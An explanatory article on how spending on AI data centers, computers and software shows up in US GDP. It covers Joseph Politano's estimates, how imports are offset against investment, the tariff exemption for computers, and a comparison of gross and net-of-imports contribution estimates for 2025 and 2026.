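# Joseph Politano on how much AI investment adds to US economic growth

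## How the national accounts record spending on AI

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a year, and its growth rate measures how fast the economy is expanding. Since 2023 American companies have spent heavily on data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts capital spending by large technology companies at more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. Economists disagree about how much such spending contributed to US growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman traced 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software, while other economists have put AI's contribution to that year's growth at about zero. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they counted.

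Joseph Politano began following this spending before it made headlines. He is a data journalist who worked at the Bureau of Labor Statistics and founded Apricitas Economics, a weekly newsletter that charts public economic data, according to *Joseph Politano*, a biography from the housing trade group NMHC. The economics podcast Macro Musings discussed the newsletter's essay *The AI Investment Boom* in 2024.

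### What GDP adds and subtracts

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a federal statistical agency, calculates GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + (exports − imports)

Investment here means business purchases of long-lived things such as buildings, machines and software, along with new housing and additions to inventories. A data center operator's purchase of servers is investment, for example, but buying shares is not.

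The minus sign in front of imports in the GDP formula confuses many people. BEA records investment by what businesses buy, and according to *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of the agency's methods handbook, this includes equipment installed in the United States whether an American or a foreign factory made it. Consumption and government spending also include foreign goods. GDP is supposed to measure only domestic production, so BEA subtracts imports to remove the foreign goods already counted in all three categories.

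If a company pays $100 for a server that an American plant assembled from $80 worth of imported chips and boards, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $80, and GDP rises by $20, the value the American plant added. If the server is imported complete, investment and imports both rise by $100 and GDP does not change. The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) applies the same arithmetic to a $30,000 car with $10,000 of foreign parts, which adds $20,000 to GDP.

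So an imported server does not reduce GDP. Noahpinion's *Why do econ journalists keep making this basic mistake?* collects news stories from 2025 that wrongly blamed a surge of imports when the first estimate for the first quarter showed the economy shrinking. When economists call AI imports a "drag" on growth, they mean the import entry that offsets the investment figure. Quoting either entry alone gives a wrong idea of what the country produced.

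### From spending to growth

A category's contribution to growth is the number of percentage points of GDP growth that it accounts for. The approximate formula is short:

contribution ≈ category's share of GDP × category's growth rate

If computers make up 1 percent of GDP and spending on them grows by 30 percent, they contribute 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth. Because GDP subtracts imports, imports of the same size that grow at the same rate contribute −0.3 points.

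How much a category of investment adds to growth depends on its size as well as its growth rate. Carpinelli and colleagues report that in the first quarter of 2025, investment in computers grew at an annualized rate of 104 percent and investment in software at 19 percent. Computers added 2.8 percentage points to the growth of total private fixed investment, and software added nearly as much, 2.4 points, because businesses spend roughly three times as much on software as on computers.

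A category's share of growth is its contribution divided by total GDP growth, so the share can change while the contribution stays the same. If GDP grows by 2 percent, the 0.3 points from computers are 15 percent of growth. If GDP grows by only 0.5 percent, the same 0.3 points are 60 percent. The share can pass 100 percent when the rest of the economy shrinks.

The formula also means that high but steady spending adds nothing to growth. If a company spends $100 billion on data centers this year and the same amount next year, it adds nothing to next year's growth, even though the second $100 billion counts toward GDP as much as the first. Private investment in power plants and power lines has been nearly steady since 2023. It rose from $111 billion in 2022 to $134 billion in 2023, then to $137 billion in 2024 and $140 billion in 2025, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment in structures*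 (2026). Before adjusting for inflation, the 2023 increase added nearly a tenth of a percentage point to GDP growth, while 2024 and 2025 added about a hundredth of a point each, despite higher spending.

### Prices, annualized rates and revisions

The formula uses real growth, which removes price changes from nominal spending, the dollars that buyers paid. Real and nominal growth can differ a lot for computers because statisticians adjust prices for quality. If a new server costs the same as last year's but does more work, the accounts show more real investment for the same money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the data center buildout in nominal dollars, notes that real growth in computers is therefore faster than nominal growth. Real growth in data center buildings is slower than nominal growth because construction costs have risen.

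Quarterly figures are usually annualized, meaning they show what would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. BEA multiplies dollar amounts by four and compounds growth rates, so a rise of 5 percent within a quarter becomes 21.6 percent, in the example from its *Estimating Methods*. The 104 percent growth in computers was therefore a rise of about a fifth in three months. Menzie Chinn's charts in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) show quarterly contributions without annualizing them, so they are roughly a quarter of the annualized size.

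Components measured in real dollars do not generally sum to the real total. BEA explains why with an example about fruit. Between two years, purchases of apples go from 10 to 20 while the price rises from $0.20 to $0.25, and purchases of oranges go from 30 to 20 while the price rises from $0.10 to $0.20. Real fruit output grew by 20 percent at the first year's prices but by 5.9 percent at the second year's. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two indexes, which gives growth of 12.7 percent, and links the results for successive periods into a chain. "Chained (2017) dollars" are 2017 spending scaled by that chain.

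The chained-dollar parts of GDP need not sum to the chained-dollar total, because the price weights change at every link. The mismatch is largest for goods whose prices have changed most. If the quality-adjusted price of computers has halved since 2017, $100 spent on them today appears as $200 in chained dollars. If another $100 is spent on something whose price has not changed, computers look like two thirds of the total when they are half. Analysts who divide the chained-dollar rise in computer investment by the chained-dollar rise in GDP will overstate what computers contributed.

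BEA gets round this by publishing contributions from an exact formula:

$$C_i = 100 \times \frac{(p_{i,t}/P_t + p_{i,t-1})\,(q_{i,t} - q_{i,t-1})}{\sum_j (p_{j,t}/P_t + p_{j,t-1})\,q_{j,t-1}}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the price and quantity of each item, and $P_t$ is the overall price index relative to the period before. This formula weights each change in quantity by a blend of the old and new prices, after removing general inflation. In the fruit example, apples contribute 34.5 points and oranges −21.8, which sum to the 12.7 percent total. The short formula gives 40 and −20. The difference is this large only because fruit prices in the example rise by about 60 percent, and the approximation is usually good from one quarter to the next.

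Finally, BEA revises its figures after publication. It issues three estimates for each quarter about a month apart, then revises several years at once every September. FloorDaily's *Q2 GDP Revised Up to 3.8% in Third Estimate* (2025) reports that BEA's estimate of annualized growth for the second quarter of 2025 rose from 3.0 percent to 3.3 and then to 3.8. The September 2025 release put growth in the first quarter at −0.6 percent. The September 2026 update covered every quarter from early 2021 to early 2026 and drew on a new Census business survey and on tax returns for 2023, according to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). By November 2026, the estimates were 0.1 percent for the first quarter of 2025 and 4 percent for the second, as charted in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

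Data revisions can substantially change AI's estimated share of growth. Average growth over the first half of 2025 was 1.6 percent in the September 2025 data and is about 2 percent in the current data. A contribution of exactly 1 point would have been 63 percent of growth then and 49 percent now, though in practice the contribution is revised too. Any estimate of that share therefore needs to be given with its data vintage, the release it came from.

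### The categories that stand in for AI

The accounts have no line for AI. Analysts have to pick from existing categories, and Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, stress that no consensus exists on which ones to pick. These are the usual candidates:

| Category | Publisher | AI-related part | What else it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | BEA | Data center servers | Ordinary office computers |
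| Information processing equipment | BEA | Servers and networking gear | Medical instruments, phone and broadcast equipment |
| Software | BEA | AI programs that firms buy or write | All other business software |
| Research and development | BEA | Some model training, chip design | Research in every other industry |
| Data center structures | Census Bureau, BEA | Buildings for AI servers | Buildings for ordinary cloud computing and storage |
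| Power facilities | BEA | Supply for AI data centers | Supply for everyone else |

There is no official split between the last two columns, but rough bounds are possible. Investment in information processing equipment and software totaled about $1.2 trillion in 2024, according to the data vintage reproduced in DBnomics' *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* (2025). Carpinelli and colleagues put that year's capital spending by the large technology companies at $245 billion, which would be about a fifth of the category if all of it had bought equipment for American data centers. But the companies also build abroad, which US investment figures exclude, and buy things unrelated to AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's gross property and equipment at the end of 2025. Including AI software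 would raise the fraction somewhat, but most of the wide category is probably ordinary business technology.

Computers and peripheral equipment is the category that most closely matches AI spending, and a trend line can help separate AI from other purchases within it. Epoch AI extends the category's 2015–2022 trend as a share of GDP to the present and attributes all spending above it to AI. The resulting estimate is too high if businesses have also bought more ordinary computers than the trend implies, and too low if they have cut back on them to pay for AI. It also becomes less reliable over time, as the old trend becomes a worse guide to what spending would have been without AI.

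AI spending is much harder to identify in software, a large category with no sub-line for AI and unclear boundaries. BEA counts programs that a firm writes for its own use as software, but it counts software bundled inside a machine as equipment. In the treatment that Carpinelli and colleagues describe, a business that pays for chatbot access for its staff is buying an intermediate input, which does not enter GDP directly, whereas a consumer's subscription to the same chatbot is consumption. They class training a new model on rented computers as research and development. Yet BEA's *Relation of Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2016) puts the cost of developing software under software, so an AI company's spending could plausibly fall in either line. Soto and colleagues include software in their own calculation and leave out research and development.

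The Census Bureau's monthly series on data center structures covers materials, labor, design work and the contractor's profit. It excludes racks and servers, as BDCnetwork's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (2026) points out, and these account for most data center spending. Construction came to roughly $3.5 billion in December 2025. BEA (2025) began listing data centers separately only in September 2025, and had previously counted them as office buildings. Not all of the buildings serve AI. Carpinelli and colleagues think conventional services still bring in most of the cloud revenue of the hyperscalers, the largest data center operators.

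All of this makes it easy to count too much as AI. There is also some risk of counting too little, because some AI servers may be misclassified as parts that businesses use up in production and so left out of the investment figures.

### Three measures of AI's effect

Analysts who agree on the categories can still measure different things. The gross contribution is the contribution of investment in the chosen categories before subtracting imports, so it counts the full $100 for the $100 server. It measures how much businesses spent, and Furman's 92 percent is a gross figure.

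The net-of-imports contribution is the gross contribution minus the part offset by imports of the same kind of goods. For the server, it is 20. It is the better guide to how much of the boom the United States produced, but calculating it requires matching imports to investment, which is difficult because the trade figures do not record whether a laptop went to an office or a home.

The counterfactual effect is the difference between actual GDP and what GDP would have been without the AI boom. For the server, it could be more than 20 if the people who assembled it spend their wages on other American goods, or less than 20 if they would otherwise have been building something else. Econbrowser's Chinn makes the related point that the short-run effect depends on how much each dollar of investment or imports changes other spending. The national accounts have no entries for these responses, so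 estimating the counterfactual effect requires a model of the economy.

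## Politano's breakdown of investment in data centers, computers and software

Politano's figures mostly measure gross spending. He uses three of the official categories: data center structures, computers and peripheral equipment, and software. *The AI Investment Boom* (Apricitas, autumn 2024) covered buildings and computers, and *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* (Apricitas, October 2025) updated those figures. *America's $1T AI Gamble* (Apricitas, February 2026) included software and put the total at more than $1 trillion a year, or about 3.5 percent of GDP.

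| | Autumn 2024 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center construction, annualized | $28.6 billion | over $41 billion | over $42 billion |
| Its rise over the year | 57% | not given | over 18% |
| Computer investment, annualized and adjusted for inflation | not given | nearly $250 billion | over $270 billion |
| Its rise over the year | 16.6% | nearly $100 billion | nearly 50% |
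| Software investment, annualized | not given | not given | over $750 billion |
| Rise over the year in tech companies' property and equipment | over $95 billion | over $180 billion | over $215 billion |
| Change over the year in tech jobs | +32,000 | not given | about −20,000 |

Data center construction is the smallest of the three categories, though it gets a lot of attention. In 2024 the country spent about as much on it as on building restaurants, bars and shops combined. Growth had slowed by February 2026 and then picked up again. Frazier (2026), in *Centers of Attention*, gives the Census Bureau's figure for April as $50.7 billion, just above public construction spending on transportation. Traders Union's *U.S. data center construction soars to record $51 billion a year* cites an update from Politano showing that construction rose 28 percent in a year and 268 percent since the launch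 of ChatGPT in late 2022.

The 268 percent rise conflicts with the February post, which gives a rise of "more than 300%" since ChatGPT at a lower level of spending. The 268 percent figure implies that construction spending was about $14 billion a year in late 2022, and the 2024 post implies about $13 billion. The February post's $42 billion is roughly triple either amount, an increase of a little over 200 percent. Politano may have meant that spending had reached 300 percent of its old level.

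According to the 2024 post, computer investment stagnated for most of the 2010s, jumped when people began working from home during the pandemic, dipped in 2022 and began rising sharply in late 2023. Spending habits changed the most among software publishers, whose real investment in equipment such as computers grew by 96 percent between 2021 and 2023, compared with 40 percent for intellectual property. Politano found no comparable boom abroad. In February 2026 computer investment in Canada and the UK was still below its 2022 highs, and Chinese investment in software and information technology had risen by about 20 percent in a year from a much lower base.

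### Testing the $1 trillion total

The February figures add up to about $1.06 trillion, so Politano's 3.5 percent implies a GDP of roughly $30 trillion. Software makes up about 70 percent of the total, computers 25 percent and buildings 4 percent.

The main problem is software, because the $750 billion includes payroll systems and inventory trackers as well as AI models, and American businesses were already buying and writing a great deal of software before ChatGPT existed. Politano writes that an "increasingly large share" of software investment goes to AI, but he doesn't give a number. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that companies producing AI models now account for "a noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output, which suggests a minority. If a tenth of software investment is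 for AI, Politano's total falls to about $390 billion, or 1.3 percent of GDP. If half is, the total is about $690 billion, or 2.3 percent. Both totals still count every office computer as AI investment.

A stricter measure counts only the increase in business spending on hardware since late 2022. According to Politano's February post, computer investment had risen 77 percent since then, or about $117 billion, and data center construction had risen by about $28 billion. The two increases total around $145 billion, or half a percent of GDP. Epoch AI's trend-based estimate also includes networking equipment, which Politano's three categories leave out.

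A smaller problem is that Politano adjusts the computer figure for inflation, so, strictly speaking, it should not be added to current-dollar spending on buildings. This probably makes little difference to the total. Even if computers cost half what they did in 2017 after adjusting for quality, current spending on them would be $135 billion and the total would still be about $930 billion.

Politano, by contrast, thinks the $1 trillion is probably too low, because official statistics handle computer parts badly and miss some software development. The official figures for computers and data center buildings give this some support. They come to only about $312 billion for all American businesses, while Apricitas puts the 2025 capital spending of Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft at $370 billion. But these companies also build abroad and buy networking and power equipment, so the gap is a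 poor measure of how much is missing. The hardware figures may well be too low, but $1 trillion would be the right figure for AI investment only if the missing spending were as large as all the non-AI software and office computers in the total, which seems unlikely.

The choice of total also affects Politano's historical comparisons. He writes that the AI boom, as a share of the economy, dwarfs the peak of the broadband buildout. On a narrower measure, hyperscalers' capital spending, the AI boom was only slightly larger in 2025. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts that spending at 1.4 percent of GDP, against 1.2 percent for telecom and fiber at their peak in 2000. The consensus forecast that Slok cites is 3 percent of GDP from 2027 to 2029, which would be more than twice the telecom peak but well below the 6.6 percent that the housing boom reached in 2005.

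### What the spending contributed to growth

According to official figures in the October 2025 post, computers and software made a gross contribution of 0.71 percentage points to annualized growth of 3.8 percent in the second quarter of 2025, or about 19 percent of that growth. Furman's 92 percent is much higher partly because it covers a wider set of equipment and a half-year in which total growth was slower. Politano calls the 0.71 "almost certainly an underestimate", again because of the missing parts. Brown charts that quarter's growth at 4 percent in the November 2026 data, which would lower the share to 18 percent if the contribution had not changed.

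The February 2026 figures allow a rough check on computers alone. At $270 billion, computer investment was about 0.9 percent of GDP, and it had grown by nearly half in a year. Multiplying the two gives about 0.45 points. This is too high, because the 0.9 percent already includes the year's growth. A year earlier computer investment was about $180 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP:

0.6 percent of GDP × 50 percent growth ≈ 0.3 percentage points

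The extra $90 billion is also about 0.3 percent of a $30 trillion economy. Whether the share comes from the start or the end of the period matters a lot for a category that grows by half, though it hardly matters for most. The calculation also assumes that computer prices are close to their 2017 level, since the $270 billion is in inflation-adjusted dollars. Data center construction set records over the same year, but it rose by only about $6 billion, which is 0.02 points of growth.

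More recent official data are similar. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that in the third quarter of 2026 computer investment grew at an annualized rate of 37.4 percent and software investment at 9.6 percent. At their February shares of GDP (0.9 percent for computers and 2.5 percent for software), computers would have contributed about 0.34 percentage points to growth and software 0.24. The contribution from computers was probably a little higher, because their share of GDP has likely risen since February. Together the two contributed nearly 0.6 points, or about 17 percent of the 3.4 percent growth in the first estimate. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the growth estimate to 4.3 percent, which would lower their share of growth to about 13 percent unless BEA also raised its figures for computers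 and software.

These are all gross contributions. In the February post Politano puts the net-of-imports contribution at only 0.3 points in the latest quarter he had.

### Measuring what the industry produces

Politano also examines AI's part in growth by industry, since BEA divides GDP by industry as well as by type of spending. Each industry's share is its value added, the value of what it produces minus the goods and services it uses up in production. The February post looks at the computing infrastructure industry, which runs data centers and rents out computing power. Its real output had risen by more than 15 percent in a year, and it contributed 0.57 percentage points of the 4.4 percent annualized growth in the third quarter of 2025, or 13 percent of the total.

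The 4.4 percent comes from an updated estimate that replaced BEA's usual third estimate after the government shutdown (tEDmag, *GDP increases in third quarter of 2025*). Equipment investment contributed much less that quarter. In the initial estimate, information processing equipment as a whole added only 0.16 points (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The other figures in that report imply another 0.30 points from intellectual property, which covers software and research across the whole economy.

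The industry figure can be larger because it measures running data centers more than building them. Suppose a company imports a server for $100 and rents it out for $40 a year. The purchase raises both investment and imports by $100 in the first year. The rental income, minus electricity and other running costs, counts as value added every year the server is in use. So a data center operator can add to growth by serving more customers, even in a quarter when its spending on servers is flat.

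It would be a mistake to add the 0.57 points to any investment contribution, because the two methods divide up the same GDP. If a data center operator's programmers write $10 worth of software for the company to keep using, BEA records $10 of software investment. The same $10 is also part of what the computing infrastructure industry produced. Adding the two figures would count it twice. (The 0.71 and 0.57 points are also for different quarters.)

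The 0.57 growth figure also does not isolate AI, because it includes the same industry's work hosting websites and storing files. But computers bought for ordinary offices do not inflate it, as they do the investment figures.

### Property, jobs and revenue

Because official data do not show which computers run AI, Politano also looks at who is buying. Tech companies' net holdings of property and equipment rose by more than $95 billion in the year before the 2024 post and by more than $215 billion in the year before the February 2026 post. By then they held nearly $700 billion, more than double the level before ChatGPT. These figures subtract depreciation, so they understate purchases, especially of servers, which lose value quickly. If a company buys $100 of new servers while its old ones lose $30 of value, its holdings rise by only $70. Holdings also include offices and other property,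 so the figures are more useful as evidence that tech companies are behind the boom than as a measure of AI spending.

Tech hiring weakened as investment grew. The tech sector added 32,000 jobs in the year before the 2024 post, a smaller gain than at any point in the nine years before the pandemic, and by February 2026 it was shrinking. Politano describes a shift from companies that hired fast and owned little to companies that buy a lot of hardware and hire nobody. IT Brew's *February tech jobs numbers paint a complicated picture* (2026) quotes him on tech losing jobs at one of the fastest rates in 20 years. The same article reports that CompTIA, a training and certification company, counted 60,000 more tech positions across the economy that month. Both can be right, because CompTIA's count includes tech jobs outside the tech industry, such as programmers at banks.

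Politano argued in 2024 that the boom's jobs were mostly outside tech, in construction and chipmaking. Later evidence fits this. Sen (2026) finds in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market* that four industries tied to data centers, utilities and related infrastructure accounted for essentially all of 2026's net job growth in construction and manufacturing. None of this shows that AI has replaced tech workers, and Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on the labor market have been small and mixed so far.

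Revenue has grown, but more slowly than investment. Revenue at software publishers, search companies and computing infrastructure providers rose 12 to 15 percent in the year before the 2024 post. In February 2026 Politano judged tech earnings healthy but saw no "massive reacceleration" at most companies, even as he expected the four big hyperscalers to spend more than $600 billion that year, over 60 percent more than in 2025.

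This is why Politano calls the spending a gamble. In October 2025 he was concerned that the White House, by exempting computers from tariffs, was steering investment toward AI and away from projects that might prove more valuable. In February 2026 he wrote that the investments will speed up American growth only if AI makes its users more productive and the companies that own the data centers earn enough from their expensive computers. Some of these companies could earn too little even if the technology works, since customers may leave for a competitor's better model.

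Politano still saw no sign of a slowdown. Most AI companies had profits from other businesses to spend, and investors were eager to give them more money. He also pointed to rising use. About 18 percent of firms said they used AI directly in their business, and the share reached 30 percent among the largest firms and in some industries. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, report that adoption is growing rapidly, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They find only small effects on productivity so far and attribute its recent pickup mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

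## What remains after imports are subtracted

American companies buy most of their data center computers from abroad, so a large share of the spending in Politano's breakdown adds to other countries' GDP. In the February 2026 Apricitas post, Politano puts US imports of computers, peripherals and parts at nearly $400 billion a year after adjusting for inflation. Imports of large computers, the kind used in data centers, had more than tripled in a year.

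Most of these goods come from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. Taiwan dominates the production of advanced chips, and most of its AI chips reach the US inside finished computers. Its GDP grew 12.4 percent between late 2024 and early 2026. Mexico assembles computers, largely around Taiwanese chips, and desktops have overtaken cars and pickup trucks as its biggest export to the US. Malaysia supplies chips and parts.

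Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed measures a wider set of goods in *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026). Waugh used a language model to sort more than 18,000 product codes by their relevance to AI infrastructure, and 645 ranked high, including refined copper and cooling equipment. On this measure, AI-related goods made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. Imports of these goods had grown 73 percent since 2023, compared with 3 percent for all other goods.

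Fortune (2026) gives $265 billion as Waugh's figure for AI imports in 2025, while *Much more than microchips* (Horwich 2026), the Minneapolis Fed's summary of the study, gives $379 billion. The $379 billion is almost certainly the 2023 total, and the $265 billion is the extra amount imported in 2025 because AI imports grew faster than other imports. Growth of 72.6 percent, the rate in Horwich's summary, would raise $379 billion to $654 billion, while growth of 2.5 percent, the rate for other goods, would raise it to $388 billion. The difference is $266 billion, which nearly matches Fortune's figure. Subtracting $71 billion of extra exports from the $265 billion leaves $194 billion. Waugh finds that the 2025 goods deficit would have been that much smaller if AI trade had grown at the same pace as other trade.

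### The tariff exemption

Importers pay almost no tariffs on these computers. In the October 2025 Apricitas post, Politano found that $34 billion of computers and parts were entering the US each month under the largest exemption from President Trump's new tariffs. In November 2025 the amount was nearly $42 billion, more than 16 percent of all US goods imports.

Politano probably overstates the case when he argues that the AI boom "would simply be impossible" if tech companies paid the tariffs that carmakers and homebuilders pay. He estimates that importers would have owed an extra $8.9 billion by that point in 2025 at a flat 10 percent, or $19.2 billion at the rates for each country, which implies an average rate of about 22 percent. Computer equipment and chips make up roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data center, according to analysts' estimates in the Washington Post article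 *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (Ovide, 2026). A 22 percent tariff on all of that would make a data center about 16 percent more expensive.

Buyers have since accepted price increases of a similar size. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annualized rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Real investment in computers still grew at a rate of 37.4 percent. Strong demand caused much of the price increase, which makes this an imperfect test, but it suggests that tariffs would have shrunk the boom without ending it. A tariff would cost more now that imports are larger. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from the tech industry lobby group CCIA, puts the cost at about $180 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what five leading tech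 companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure and other major projects in 2026.

Politano also argues that the exemption favors AI over other industries, and the evidence for this claim is stronger. A company pays tariffs on equipment for an aerospace factory but not on computers for a data center. Waugh estimates that the effective tariff rate at the end of 2025 was 4.5 percent on AI-related goods and 12.1 percent on other goods.

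The exemption can't be the main reason that AI investment pulled ahead, though. Knightley's (2026) analysis for the bank ING, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, reports that business investment outside tech was already falling in the last quarter of 2024, before the new tariffs. Computer investment had taken off a year earlier. The exemption also helps data centers less than it helps computers. Politano points out that transformers, batteries and switches still face tariffs, which makes it harder for power companies to supply the data centers.

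The exemption was still in place in early December 2026, although the law around it had changed:

- In January 2026 a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips took effect, but it spared chips for US data centers. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered in the first half of the year without meaningfully paying it.
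- In February the Supreme Court struck down some of Trump's other tariffs. Exemptions had covered about 69 percent of AI-related imports, and Horwich reports that the ruling changed little for them.
- A review that could have ended the data center carve-out was due on July 1. The government had not published it by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.
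- In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming but would spare companies that commit to manufacturing in the US (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Politano had thought this the most likely design a year earlier.
- On November 25 the US trade office proposed tariffs of 15 percent on Taiwanese goods, with a fallback of up to 25 percent. The draft leaves out servers and processors but taxes power supplies, fans and batteries that ship separately, unless they are for civil aircraft, according to 羅 (2026), in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*. The office is taking written comments until January 5, 2027.

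The November proposal would keep the imbalance that Politano criticized, with computers exempt and much of the equipment that powers them taxed.

### Estimates of the net contribution

In the February post, Politano estimates that AI investment net of imports contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 4.4 percent annualized growth in the third quarter of 2025, or about 7 percent of it. For the whole year, he told Ovide, the contribution was about 0.2 points of 2.2 percent growth, or about 9 percent. By comparison, his gross figure for the second quarter was 0.71 points.

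Goldman Sachs told Ovide that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025. The bank's earlier work gives some idea of its approach. In September 2025 its analysts counted equipment, structures, software and research, and net exports of AI-related goods and services. They found that AI had added only $45 billion to officially measured GDP since 2022, or about 0.1 points of growth a year (Fortune, 2025). Their own broader measure gave $160 billion, or 0.3 points a year. "Basically zero" is consistent with the bank's earlier reading of the official data, though the bank has thought those data miss a good deal of AI's contribution.

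Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtract imports of tech goods from investment in information processing equipment and software. This cuts the contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from above 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. They get 0.6 points for the second quarter and 0.2 for the third, close to Politano's 0.3. They put the average at around 20 percent of growth over the three quarters, but their rounded figures imply nearer 15 percent, since the contributions sum to 1.1 points and the growth rates they use (−0.6, 3.8 and 4.3 percent) sum to 7.5.

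Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve add up software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers, peripherals and parts. They don't subtract all of those imports, because some of the computers go to households. They scale imports down by

$$w = \frac{\text{capital goods}}{\text{capital goods} + \text{consumer goods}}$$

where both terms cover all US imports of that type, apart from cars and food. If capital goods were $60 of every $100, they would count 60 percent of computer imports against AI. They scale exports in the same way. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* gives their results for two quarters:

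- Fourth quarter of 2025: 0.75 − 0.61 = 0.14 points
- First quarter of 2026: 1.18 − 0.45 = 0.73 points

(Axios reports the 0.73 and the 0.45, and the 1.18 is their sum.)

Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* attributes a different first-quarter figure to the same Fed economists: 0.63 percentage points out of 1.6 percent growth, compared with 0.73 out of 2.1 percent in Axios. The two probably used different data vintages, since their growth rates also differ. The share of growth is similar, at 39 percent in Econbrowser and 35 percent in Axios.

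The scaling of imports greatly affects the net figure. TD Securities, which also looked at the fourth quarter of 2025, estimated that AI investment added 0.7 points before imports, nearly the same as the Fed economists' gross figure. It then subtracted 1.3 points for imports of computers and semiconductors, leaving about −0.6 (TMGM's *US GDP*). If the Fed economists' weight was around 0.6, their import drag without it would have been about 1 point and their net figure about −0.3. TD's inclusion of semiconductors could account for most of the remaining gap between the two net figures.

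| Estimate | Period | GDP growth used | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Italy economists | Q1 2025 | −0.6% | 0.3 points |
| Bank of Italy economists | Q2 2025 | 3.8% | 0.6 points |
| Bank of Italy economists | Q3 2025 | 4.3% | 0.2 points |
| Politano | Q3 2025 | 4.4% | 0.3 points |
| TD Securities | Q4 2025 | 1.4% | −0.6 points |
| Federal Reserve economists | Q4 2025 | not given | 0.14 points |
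| Politano | All of 2025 | 2.2% | 0.2 points |
| Goldman Sachs | All of 2025 | not given | "basically zero" |
| Federal Reserve economists | Q1 2026 | 2.1% | 0.73 points |

The estimates for 2025 are closer than the headlines about them suggest, with Politano and Goldman only about 0.2 percentage points apart. AI investment's share of growth is much less stable because it changes whenever total growth is revised. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, shows revised growth of 0.2 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025, down from the 1.4 percent that TD used. A contribution of 0.14 points would be 10 percent of growth before the revision and 70 percent after it.

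Software probably makes up most of what remains after imports are subtracted, because imports offset most of the investment in computers and buildings contribute very little. Much of that software has little to do with AI, so even a small net figure may overstate AI's contribution.

### The picture in 2026

Knightley's estimate is much higher than those for 2025. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, computers and software accounted for 44 percent of growth before subtracting imports, and 36 percent after subtracting net imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. Knightley lowers this to about a third to allow for spending unrelated to AI.

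Subtracting imports removes so little partly because of the price adjustment. Knightley converts imports to real terms with a price index for electronic components. Those prices have surged, so a big rise in dollar imports becomes a smaller rise in real imports. If the prices of complete servers have risen less than those of their components, Knightley subtracts too little.

Chinn's charts show a smaller contribution. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) compares investment in information equipment and software with imports of computers and semiconductors, and finds that the two roughly cancel out in every recent quarter except the second quarter of 2026. That includes the first quarter, for which the Fed economists found 0.73 points. Chinn subtracts semiconductor imports as well as computer imports, and doesn't scale imports down.

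The third quarter of 2026 followed the same pattern. After the first estimate in October, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) described a big contribution from AI investment but a "more modest" one after subtracting imports, and attributed most of the change from the previous quarter to inventories. When BEA raised its growth estimate in November, it revised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports up, and Chinn's updated calculation in Econbrowser again showed that the investment and imports were about equal. So even in a quarter of very fast growth, the direct net contribution was close to zero by Chinn's method. It would probably be positive by the Fed economists' method, which subtracts less.

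Imports have kept rising since. Total goods imports reached a record $365 billion in October, according to *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Imports of capital goods rose that month, although the early figures don't separate out computers.

### Is the subtraction right?

All of these estimates assume that the imported computers are the same ones that businesses count as AI investment. That can't be entirely true, because Politano's import figure of nearly $400 billion is well above the $270 billion that businesses invested in computers. Households buy some of the imported computers, American factories build imported parts into other machines, and some of the goods are re-exported. Subtracting household laptops from AI investment makes AI's contribution look too small.

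But contributions depend on the growth of imports, for which the assumption is much safer. Imports with high and low relevance to AI followed nearly identical trends until 2024, when imports of the AI goods rose sharply. Monroe (2026), in *AI-related inputs drove U.S. businesses’ import growth in 2025*, likewise finds that AI-related goods drove most of the recent growth in businesses' imported inputs. If most of the extra computers are servers, the Fed economists' weight is too low, because it reflects the average mix of capital and consumer goods across all imports. Their net figures would then be too high.

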